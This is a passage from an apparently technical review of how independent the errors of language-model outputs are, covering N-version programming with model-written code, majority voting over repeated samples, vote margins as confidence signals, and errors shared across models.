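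Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for one of the smaller faults, because the specification leaves unclear whether a program should measure the angle inside or outside a corner. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when the comparison function rounds to six digits. The circle mistake is harder to blame on the wording, since the requirement that points fit inside a circle is clear enough and the agents used the wrong formula.

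### Measuring the gain against independence

The launch interceptor problem is only one task, and a single common mistake can dominate the results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, covers 224 programming contest problems. The researchers started with 1,651 problems and removed those that most model-written programs solved or that most failed, along with those whose human-written solutions averaged under 50 lines. Each of twelve models wrote five programs for every combination of language (Python, C++, Java, C or Rust) and prompt, which made 900 programs per problem. One prompt asked only for a solution, another asked for step-by-step reasoning first, and the third asked for an unconventional solution.

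A program had to pass three basic tests to enter the comparison, and 41% did not. The researchers then drew groups of three or five from the accepted programs and counted a group as correct on a problem only if the majority passed every test. Redundancy effectiveness, introduced in the first section, is

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

R_vote is the share of problems the group solves, R_single is the average share its members solve alone, and R_independent is the share the group would solve if its members failed independently. To calculate R_independent, Nogueira and colleagues use each program's pass rate on a problem's tests to find the probability that a majority passes one test, then raise that probability to the power of the number of tests.

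Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests. None of them solves the problem alone, so R_single is zero. If their failures were independent, a majority vote would pass any given test with probability 0.972, and all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or 75%. If the three programs fail the same test, the vote fails it too, and the effectiveness is zero. If they fail three different tests, the vote passes all ten, and the effectiveness is 1/0.75, or 1.33. The ratio is undefined for a group with no expected gain under independence, so the researchers add up the actual gains over many groups and divide by the sum of the expected gains.

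Average reliability rose from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five. (The 88% is hard to reconcile with the report that only 68% of the accepted programs passed every test. Giving each problem equal weight may explain part of the gap.) Redundancy effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so the two extra programs brought the vote barely closer to the reliability that independent failures would allow.

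### Models, languages and prompts

The researchers compared groups of programs that share a model, a language or a prompt with groups that mix them, to find out what makes programs fail differently.

| Shared or mixed feature | Three programs, shared | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, shared | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
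| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most. In groups of three, each of the twelve models was more effective when combined with other models than with more of its own programs. Mixing languages helped less, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all, even though one prompt explicitly asked for something unusual. The figure of 0.27 may make repeated sampling look better than it is, because the programs in a same-model group could still differ in language and prompt.

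Same-model groups nevertheless solved more problems. With three programs, they solved 92%, compared with 90% for mixed groups. This happened because strong models had more programs accepted by the entry test, so they supplied a disproportionate share of the same-model groups. Effectiveness measures how much voting improves on the individual programs, which may be very little when those programs are already good.

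Some combinations of models worked much better than others. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. With Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, voting over five programs made the results worse. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems, but GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. A developer who knows which model is best may therefore gain nothing by adding another, and Nogueira and colleagues recommend testing the best single model before building a group.

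Programs that look different can still have the same fault. On a similarity scale from zero to one, two C++ programs for the same problem scored 0.76 on average if one model wrote both and 0.55 if two models did. Much of this difference was in surface wording, such as names and common phrases, and less in the structure of the code. The researchers also read about 650 partly correct programs by hand. In one problem, which was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged.

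For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues also measured how far the number of shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. The average was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The gap between same-model and mixed-model pairs was also about twice as wide on edge cases. At least part of the increase in the average comes from the number of tests, since there were about ten ordinary tests per problem and 21 edge cases. Two programs with identical failures score 3 on ten tests and about 4.5 on 21. Some increase is plausible, because Knight and Leveson had expected people to make the same mistakes on boundary cases, but the two averages exaggerate the difference.

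### Inputs that are hard for people and for models

Under Littlewood and Miller's theory of diverse methods, a human-written program and a model-written one would make a good pair if people and models found different inputs hard. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested this on three small tasks from the contest website that van der Meulen had used. Fourteen models wrote 24,800 programs for each task in C, C++, Java and Pascal. The researchers compared these with thousands of human programs submitted before language models were in common use. As in van der Meulen's study, they counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed, and they did not test voting.

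In one task, the program receives two whole numbers and must find the longest sequence that a certain rule generates from any number between them. About 43% of the human-written programs failed on each of 3,725 tests out of 5,000. That is exactly the number of possible tests in which the first number is larger than the second, so many programmers probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trouble with just as many tests. The commercial models failed on the same tests only about 2.5% of the time.

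In a task about factorials, the pattern was reversed. On most tests, between 5% and 20% of the human-written programs failed, compared with more than 20% of the programs from either group of models, perhaps because the models did not follow the required output format. Model-written programs therefore share some failures with human-written ones but also fail in other ways. Almeida and colleagues found that pairing a human-written program with a model-written one usually reduced failures more than pairing two programs from the same source, and occasionally more than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

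The researchers report some enormous gains, but these are weak evidence of diversity. To simulate better development, they gradually removed the least reliable programs until nearly all that remained were perfect. If only one program in a pool of N ever fails, a pair drawn at random fails N times less often than a single program, because both draws have to pick the failing one. The gain is then the number of programs in the pool. In the factorial task, the models wrote 1,205 perfect programs, and the reported gain for highly reliable programs is a factor of 1,206. For the human-written programs, the numbers are 2,091 and 2,093.

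The same caution applies to Almeida and colleagues' most striking result on programming languages. Pairing C++ and Java programs gave a 44,378-fold gain when models wrote them, compared with 193-fold when people did. The team concludes that changing the language makes a model construct its solution differently. Nogueira and colleagues' increase from 0.37 to 0.44 is a better guide to the size of the effect, because it does not depend on pools in which almost every program is perfect.

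Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 made the models' failures overlap less in two of the three tasks. At the highest setting, pairing two model-written programs reduced failures in those tasks by factors of 3.5 and 4.7. In the factorial task, the factor stayed near 1.15 at every temperature. Raising the temperature also reduced the number of usable programs in one task from 3,723 to 1,964.

### Similar results, different conclusions

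Ron and colleagues present their results as the best support so far for having coding agents write several versions of a program. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models fall short of the independence the method requires. The two groups' measurements differ less than their conclusions.

Nogueira and colleagues' measure can also be used on the launch interceptor programs if a program or a group counts as correct when it never failed in a million inputs. Of the single programs, 56% were correct, compared with 68% of the groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, at the failure rates that the published figures imply, about 89% of the groups would have been correct. Voting therefore gained 12 of the 33 percentage points that independent failures would have given, an effectiveness of 0.37. On the contest problems, effectiveness was 0.27 for programs from one model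 and 0.44 for programs from mixed models.

The difference in tone comes mostly from what each group compared voting with. Ron and colleagues compared it with an average single program, which it beats easily. Nogueira and colleagues compared it with independence and with the best single model, and it did worse in both comparisons. Voting would also have lost to the best single model in the launch interceptor experiment, because none of the eleven accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed, but nobody could have known that before running a million tests against a trusted reference program. Voting is most useful to someone who cannot tell which program is best, whereas both groups could tell because they had the correct answers.

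### Larger systems and repeated samples

All of these tasks are small, and the program keeps no information from one input to the next. A bank's ledger or a flight control system does carry information forward, so a single error can corrupt later results, and two correct programs that handle an early input differently can give different results later. Ron and colleagues list such long-running services as future work.

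The nearest thing to a large example is the drawing application described in *Jas* (Hickey, 2026). Hickey used Anthropic's Claude models to build five versions (Rust, Swift, OCaml, Python and a less complete one for web browsers) in 120 to 160 hours of evening work. The versions are far from independent, because each one reads and executes the same specification of about 23,000 lines when it starts. Hickey compared them by hand instead of having them vote, and did not measure how often they failed.

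The disagreements helped find gaps in the specification, but a vote would have resolved some of them badly. When a user reduced a color's saturation to zero and raised it again, two versions restored the original hue and two turned the color red, so a vote would have tied. In a similar case involving black ink, three of the four desktop versions lost the user's color. Hickey decided that the fourth version, which kept the color, was right and changed the specification to match. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong behavior.

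In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a comment on Hickey's paper posted to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) suggested that different models might share weaknesses, as people with similar teaching do. Thomas hoped for further research before anyone claimed that the technique was good enough for safety applications. The measurements by Ron, Nogueira and their colleagues support that caution, and both studies used tasks with far clearer specifications than most large systems have.

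Neither study measured what happens when one current frontier model answers the same prompt many times, although that is the cheapest way to get several programs. Ron and colleagues took one program from each configuration, so they could not separate a model's consistent mistakes from chance ones. Nogueira and colleagues took five, but they left out the largest frontier systems, partly because of cost, and did not report votes over programs generated with the same model, language and prompt. Five samples are also too few to estimate θ(x) well. If the true value is 0.4, the standard error is about 0.22, which is too large to tell whether a larger vote would help or hurt.

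## Measurements of repeated answers from one model

Short answers are easier to study than programs because software can draw thousands of them and check each against the known correct answer. Wang and colleagues first tested self-consistency in 2022, and voting over 40 samples raised a model's score on grade-school math problems by about 18 percentage points. Researchers have since published logs with far more samples per question, which show where the improvement stops and why.

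### Ten thousand answers to the same problem

Bay and Yearick reanalyzed the logs that Brown and colleagues released in 2024, which contain 10,000 answers to each problem from two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.

| Model and problem set | One sample right | Vote right | At least one sample right | Error correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% | 0.41 |
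| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 27% | Not measured | 98% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 48% | Not measured | 98% | 0.61 |

The smaller model's majority vote on GSM8K levels off at 87% accuracy. On the other 13% of problems, the model finds the right answer at least once in 10,000 tries but gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If the model's errors were independent across problems, a majority vote over 25 answers would be right more than 99% of the time.

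Another log in the same analysis contains 256 answers from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single answer is right on 27% of the problems. The vote reaches 45% by about 64 answers and hardly changes after that, although at least one of the 256 answers is right on 88% of the problems. Bay and Yearick's figures divide the problems into four groups.

| How often the model gives the right answer | Share of problems | Large vote |
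|---|---|---|
| More than half of the time | 20% | Right |
| Less than half of the time, but more often than any other answer | 25% | Right |
| At least once in 256 tries, but less often than some wrong answer | 43% | Wrong |
| Never in 256 tries | 12% | Wrong |

More than half of the problems the vote gets right are therefore ones on which most samples are wrong but the wrong answers are scattered, as Wang and colleagues had hypothesized. Bay and Yearick advise drawing about as many samples as the effective number of answers, which would have been too few here. The effective number had a median of 13, but the vote kept improving until about 64 samples.

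The log covers five separate sessions, so Bay and Yearick could check whether repeated answers to the same problem are independent. If something in a session affected all of its answers, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance, but the variation barely exceeded chance. They estimated the dependence within a problem at 0.0007, compared with an error correlation of 0.40 across problems. With so little dependence, 256 answers to one problem are equivalent to about 217 independent ones, and a success rate of 50% would typically drift by little more than one percentage point between sessions. The model's answers therefore satisfy almost exactly the conditional independence that Eckhardt and Lee had to assume for human programmers.

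### Gains for newer reasoning models

The Llama models in these logs date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) sampled eleven newer open-weight models, most of them from 2025, that write out long chains of reasoning. They collected at least 80 answers per problem and used the most common one to estimate the result of a vote over unlimited answers. Despite the title, their method is a plurality vote and uses no scorer. The table gives results for four of the models on AIME 2025, a high-school math competition with 30 problems; GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each; and MATH-500.

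| Model | AIME 2025, one sample | AIME 2025, vote | GPQA-Diamond, one sample | GPQA-Diamond, vote | MATH-500, one sample | MATH-500, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 83.3% | 65.8% | 72.7% | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 90.0% | 64.2% | 72.2% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 60.0% | 73.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.8% | 90.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

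Voting raised the accuracy of every model on every benchmark that Komiyama and colleagues tested. The gains ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points on AIME 2025 and from 1 to 8 on GPQA-Diamond. However, each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points.

Komiyama and colleagues also published counts for each AIME problem, which show that an answer can win the vote with a small share of the total. On problem 13, only 17 of GPT-OSS-20B's 85 answers were right, but no wrong answer was as common, so the vote was right. On problem 30, 14 of 85 were right and the vote was wrong. Phi-4-reasoning got problem 22 right in 45 of 160 tries, a larger share than in either of those cases, but the vote was wrong because the incorrect answer 60671 was more common.

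AIME answers are always whole numbers below 1,000, so neither 60671 nor 487/3, the answer that won Phi-4-reasoning's vote on problem 13, could have been correct. A simple format check would have rejected both answers, which won two of this model's five wrong votes. On problem 22, the right answer might then have won.

Applying the formula for ρ to these counts gives an error correlation of about 0.46 for both models. The estimate is rough because there are only thirty problems, but it is close to the figures for Llama 3 on GSM8K. These models are much more capable than Llama 3, and the problems are much harder.

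### Repeated failures of current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2026, on 544 prompts that people find easy. One prompt requires counting the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model tried each prompt six times. The paper did not test majority voting, but its results give an upper limit on a vote's accuracy, because a vote must fail when all six attempts are wrong.

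| Model | One try wrong | All four tries wrong | All four wrong if independent | Most a vote of four could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0.00002% | 0.1 points |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.0001% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 0.002% | 1.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% | 5.8% | 0.006% | 3.0 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 0.4% | 10.6 points |
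| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 1.0% | 14.9 points |

When GPT-6.2 Astra fails a prompt once, it nearly always fails it every time. The rates imply an error correlation above 0.9 for this model, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models. Voting therefore helps least with the models that give the best single answers.

Longer reasoning seems to remove the same occasional errors that a vote would, and to leave the persistent ones. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 94.9% of single tries and got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of prompts, so a vote could have raised accuracy by up to three points. At the highest setting, single-try accuracy rose to 97.8%, but the share of prompts with at least one success in four stayed at 97.9%, so a vote could have added at most 0.1 points.

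These results are not representative of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. A few of the Claude models' failures were refusals. On most other tasks, models may fail less often on a single try, and their failures may be less persistent.

### Questions with two possible answers

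Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on yes/no and true/false questions, where wrong answers cannot scatter over many values as they can in math. Five open-weight models answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures. The questions covered general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training.

Voting did not consistently improve accuracy. At temperature 1, excluding the common-sense questions, the vote was within four percentage points of the average single sample in fourteen of the fifteen combinations of model and question set, sometimes above and sometimes below. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B on factual questions, where voting raised accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%. On future events, both single samples and votes were right about half the time, as guessing would be. Weighting each vote by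 the model's reported confidence did not help consistently either.

Most sets had 100 questions and the expert set had only 35, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of a few points. The largest effect was on common-sense questions, where the vote scored 23 to 24 points below the average sample for three of the four models tested. Voting can cause such a drop if a model is wrong slightly more often than right on a great many questions, but three nearly identical drops look more like a scoring problem.

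Two-option questions are arguably the least favorable setting for a plurality vote, because every wrong sample supports the same wrong answer, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard them as the most favorable. On the expert questions, the average sample was right 10% to 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. When most samples for a question are wrong, adding votes makes a wrong result more likely. The basic prompt also asked for just "YES" or "NO", whereas self-consistency relies on varied chains of reasoning.

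The researchers also measured how concentrated wrong answers are in math, using 200 samples on each of 128 problems from MATH and 128 from AIME. On problems where the most common answer was wrong, that answer accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong samples on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME, depending on the model. Looking only at these problems favors concentrated errors, so wrong answers are probably more scattered across all problems. Still, when a vote fails on MATH, the usual reason is that the model keeps producing one particular wrong answer, which more samples would not change.

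### Evidence in the middle of a long document

Position bias, a model's tendency to rely more on some parts of a long text than others, makes every sample likely to miss the same evidence. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, Byerly and Khashabi (2026) drew eight samples per question from eight models on seven sets of long-document tasks. Majority voting improved significantly on a single greedy answer in only three of the 56 combinations of model and task set.

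In most of these tests, which asked for summaries or free-form answers, GPT-4o read the eight samples and picked the best. Byerly and Khashabi used a plurality vote only for QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about texts averaging 5,000 words. None of the models improved significantly there, and Llama-3.1-8B lost between 4 and 8 points. Part of that loss may be unrelated to position, because they compared a vote over samples at temperature 1 with a greedy answer, and the individual samples may have been worse than that answer.

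Byerly and Khashabi isolated the effect of position in a more controlled experiment. They placed one relevant document among up to 29 irrelevant ones and asked the model to identify it. When the relevant document was last of 30, all eight samples missed it nearly 60% of the time. In one example, seven of the eight samples relied on the first document when the answer was in the last. When the model had to answer the question instead, evidence in the middle was the hardest to use, and going from eight samples to sixteen improved accuracy by less than one point.

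Byerly and Khashabi describe this as a violation of the independence that self-consistency assumes. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the draws can still be independent on each prompt, but the position of the evidence raises θ(x) for all of them. This is one of the few cases where researchers can see what makes an input difficult and change it without changing the question. Shuffling the documents before each sample would move the evidence each time, so one bad position would no longer affect every vote.

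### Changing the temperature or the wording

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to vary a model's answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the winning answer in only 2.9% of 1,575 question-model pairs. They conclude that temperature changes the answers superficially without making the errors independent.

This result was almost guaranteed for one-word answers. Changing the temperature makes a less likely token more or less frequent but never makes it the most likely. If a model's first token is its "yes" or "no" answer, the winning answer can therefore change only by chance in a close vote. If a model reasons first, temperature can affect the reasoning and may change which answer the model reaches most often. The winner changed in 6.6% of cases for GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, and in 0.4% for Gemma-3-4B. Denisov-Blanch and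 colleagues suggest that smaller models may be more sensitive to temperature, but Gemma-3-4B is the smallest of the five models.

Byerly and Khashabi tried temperatures of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, which changed overall accuracy but did not remove position bias. They also tried putting the question before the documents, after them, or both. This choice made a difference of up to 20 points when the model had to find a document, but every format did badly when that document came late in a long set.

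Bay and Yearick have proposed a direct test, on math problems, of whether more varied answers raise the level at which the majority vote stops improving. The test would draw at least 256 answers to each of 200 or more problems, at several temperatures and with varied prompts. They predict that the level will rise but have not run the test.

The best evidence that rewording a prompt makes votes more independent is indirect. Kelly and colleagues wrote their prompts in families of four, changing names, the order of clauses or details of a picture while keeping the task the same. For the twelve best models, the correlation between failures within a family was 0.09 to 0.20. For repeated tries at a single prompt, their figures imply a correlation of at least 0.5. By the formula for the effective number of votes, four different prompts from a family would be worth at least 2.5 independent votes,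 while four tries at one prompt would be worth at most 1.6. In most of the families where one of these models failed, it failed just one prompt and solved each of the other three on all six tries.

This suggests that many persistent failures depend on details of the prompt and would disappear if someone rephrased it. But the related prompts can have different correct answers, so a system could not simply pool their votes. Changing a picture may also have a larger effect than rewording a sentence. In the programming experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, mixing prompts barely reduced shared failures. Rewording the question between samples is easy enough to try, but these measurements do not show that it works.

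### The margin of a vote

A vote's margin, the number of votes by which the winner leads, is a natural measure of confidence. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what it would mean for independent voters who choose between two answers and are each right with probability p. If neither answer is more likely in advance, a majority with a lead of d votes is right with probability

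1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

If each of fourteen voters is right with probability p = 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. After an 8–6 vote, the probability that the majority is right falls to 84.5%, the same as after a 2–0 vote, because it depends only on the size of the lead. Some dissent is normal even among very accurate voters. With twenty voters who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two voters dissent 61% of the time.

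If the samples come from one model, p in the formula must be the model's accuracy on that particular question, which nobody knows in advance. Using the model's average accuracy instead can make the result far too confident. The table uses the running example, in which samples fail 1% of the time on the easy 90% of questions and 60% of the time on the rest, so the model's average accuracy is 93.1%. Each question has only one possible wrong answer.

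| Result of seven votes | Share of questions | Winner is wrong | Predicted from average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 84.2% | 0.33% | 0.000001% |
| 6–1 | 7.4% | 18% | 0.0002% |
| 5–2 | 3.6% | 73% | 0.04% |
| 4–3 | 4.8% | 60% | 6.9% |

A 5–2 majority is wrong nearly three times in four. Easy questions rarely produce two dissenting votes, so a 5–2 split almost always means the question is hard, and on hard questions the majority is usually wrong. A 5–2 majority is wrong more often than a 4–3 majority because, on hard questions, a larger majority is more likely to be wrong.

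The margin is still useful in this example. If a system answers only when all seven samples agree, it answers 84% of the questions and gets 0.33% of those wrong. It abstains on the rest or passes them to a person. Answering every question with one sample gives an error rate of 6.9%, and voting on every question gives 7.1%. Abstaining lowers the error rate because the model is inconsistent on the questions it tends to get wrong.

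Unanimity is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the model repeats its mistakes. If samples fail 95% of the time on the hard questions instead of 60%, seven matching answers are wrong 7.7% of the time, which is not much better than the 10.4% error rate of a single sample.

Some current models resemble this second case. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all four tries for 97.5% of prompts and wrong on all four for 2.1%. If its wrong answers to a prompt match, a system that accepts an answer only when all four tries agree would still be wrong about 2.1% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a single try. Under the same assumption, the error rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would fall from 31% to 24%. The system would catch more errors if the wrong answers differ between tries, but Kelly and colleagues do not report how often they match.

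The vote margin can therefore serve as a confidence signal only after someone has measured how often the majority answer is correct at each margin, using questions with known answers that resemble those the system will face. A threshold that works for math problems may be useless for long documents, where nearly all the answers can agree because the model missed the same page every time.

### Stopping when the winner is clear

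Margins have a safer use, which is to decide how many samples to draw. Komiyama and colleagues sample one answer at a time and stop once the leading answer is very likely to be the model's most common one. After each sample, their rule estimates the probability P that the current leader would also win an unlimited vote. The estimate uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about several proportions at once, and reserves a small weight for answers that have not yet appeared. The rule then calculates

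s × P / (1 − P),

where s is the number of different answers so far. Sampling stops when this score, which approximates a measure of evidence called the Bayes factor, reaches a chosen threshold or when the system has drawn a maximum number of samples.

With the settings that Komiyama and colleagues used, one answer gives a score of about 14, three matching answers about 89 and four about 204. If two answers match and a third differs, the score is about 4. With a threshold of 100, the system would stop after four matching answers but continue after a 2–1 split. The number of samples it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities of the two most common answers, so most samples go to questions where those two answers are almost equally likely.

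When sampling could stop early, GPT-OSS-20B needed an average of three samples per problem on MATH-500 to match the accuracy of a fixed ten-sample vote, and an average of about ten to match a fixed 100-sample vote. Computation fell by a smaller proportion than the number of samples, because the problems where sampling stops early also tend to have short answers.

The rule does not check whether the most common answer is correct. On one AIME problem, none of GPT-OSS-20B's 85 answers was right. Stopping early on such a problem only means that the system generates fewer answers before returning a wrong one.

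## Measurements of votes across different models

Repeated samples from one model share all of its weaknesses. Models from different companies differ in training data, size and design, so they may fail on different questions, like programs written using Littlewood and Miller's two development methods. In practice, the errors of different models overlap less than those of repeated samples, but still far more than they would if they were independent.

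### Errors that models have in common

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how much errors overlap within a model and between models on Fermi problems, which call for rough estimates of quantities. Fifteen open-weight models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. Because the answers are numbers, they can be averaged on a logarithmic scale instead of put to a vote, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. By the formula for the effective number of votes, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models are equivalent to 1.65.

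All fifteen models overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, typically switching from one to the other at about two million. This bias explains only about 17% of the error that a model's answers to the same question share. Similar training text, awkward questions and mistakes in the answer key could contribute to the rest.

On multiple-choice tests, researchers can also check whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%, though some agreement above those rates is expected because some wrong options are more tempting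 than others. One pair of models from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree even when a question has no correct answer. They gave models 10,000 random 32-character strings and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models reached as high as 0.35. Kappa is 0 if two models agree only as often as their overall preferences for certain letters would predict, and 1 if they always agree. The pattern was similar at temperatures 0 and 1.

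Shared factual knowledge cannot explain this agreement, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute it to biases the models have in common. The experiment does not show how much these biases contribute to errors on real questions. A random string may contain a capital B, which could push two models toward the same option without any deeper similarity between them. On math problems from the MATH dataset, when several models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

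### Better models make more similar mistakes

More accurate models tend to have more errors in common. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Being from the same company adds only 2.2 points. On the larger leaderboard, the figures are 5.0 points for accuracy and 6.6 for a shared company. The same trend appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

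Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions because both are usually right. To correct for this, Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divided by the largest value that difference could take. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

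Part of this trend could arise because stronger models stop missing easy questions, and the ones they still miss may be those that mislead all models. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so this is unlikely to be the main cause. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. When the key is wrong, the best models may agree on the right answer and be scored as sharing an error. Such cases make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded errors because it makes fewer real ones.

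### Questions that every model gets wrong

The all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong, limits the accuracy of voting and routing. On those questions, a vote cannot return the right answer, whatever weights it uses. Neither can a router, which is software that picks one model to answer each question. The accuracy of either system is therefore at most 100% minus the all-wrong rate. A system that composes a new answer after reading the others could exceed this limit.

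Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the all-wrong rate for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Task | Every model wrong | 95% interval | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 3.0% to 8.1% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Contest programming | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 2.6% to 17.6% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
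| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% to 3% | 84.6% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 6.2% to 22.0% | 77% | 87.3% |

The intervals are wide because the rates are based on few questions. For programming, where Chen tested 18 models, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 18%. The data therefore do not show that joint failure is more common in programming than in math.

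The contrast between the two GPQA rows is clearer. Chen took 79 of the science questions, removed the answer options and asked them again. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. All the models failed the same ten questions, whereas in multiple-choice form at least one model had answered each question correctly. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. If 52 models each guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right, but no router could identify which. A ceiling of 100% on a multiple-choice test is therefore not a realistic target. The free-response figure is uncertain too, because the five language models that graded the answers may have shared errors.

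### What pairwise correlations leave out

Researchers usually summarize how much models' errors overlap by averaging the error correlation over pairs of models. For three or more models, this average does not determine how often all of them are wrong on the same question. In both cases below, three models answer 100 questions. Each model is wrong on 10 of them, and each pair is wrong together on 4, so every pair has an error correlation of 0.33.

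| Models that are wrong | Questions in case A | Questions in case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 78 |
| Exactly one | 6 | 18 |
| Exactly two | 12 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 4 |

A perfect router would answer every question correctly in case A but miss 4 in case B. If wrong answers match, a majority vote fails on 12 questions in case A, which is worse than a single model, and on only 4 in case B. Majority voting can therefore do worse in the case where a perfect router does better, even when the correlations are identical.

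Chen compared the measured all-wrong rate with the prediction of a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. The statistical model assumes that each question has a hidden difficulty common to all the language models, and that each language model adds its own random variation. Both quantities follow a bell curve, and a language model fails when their sum passes a threshold. On MATH-500, the predicted all-wrong rate is 2.1%, or about 7 questions, compared with the 17 observed. The observed rate is about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Allowing a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs raises the prediction only to 2.3%. For programming, the ratio of observed to predicted rates is 3.1, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.2.

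The gap between the observed and predicted all-wrong rates grows with the number of models. The prediction is exact for two models because the correlation describes pairs. As more models are added, the predicted rate falls toward zero, since a bell curve implies that some model will eventually answer each question correctly. Chen attributes the excess to a small set of questions that every model gets wrong.

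Faulty grading would produce such a set. Chen's software compared each model's final answer with the answer key, so a correct answer in an unexpected form would count as wrong for every model that gave it. The best of the 67 models scored 83.6% on these problems, well below the single-sample scores that Komiyama and colleagues measured for smaller models on the full set. Some of the 17 joint failures may therefore be grading errors, but confirming this would require reading the answers.

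(The prediction also depends on using the right correlation. The hidden scores have a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation between the resulting right-or-wrong records is only 0.53. An early version of Chen's analysis used the second number and concluded that joint failures were 32 times more common than predicted.)

The same statistical model gives a limit for very large votes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that, as the number of models grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches

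Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √r),

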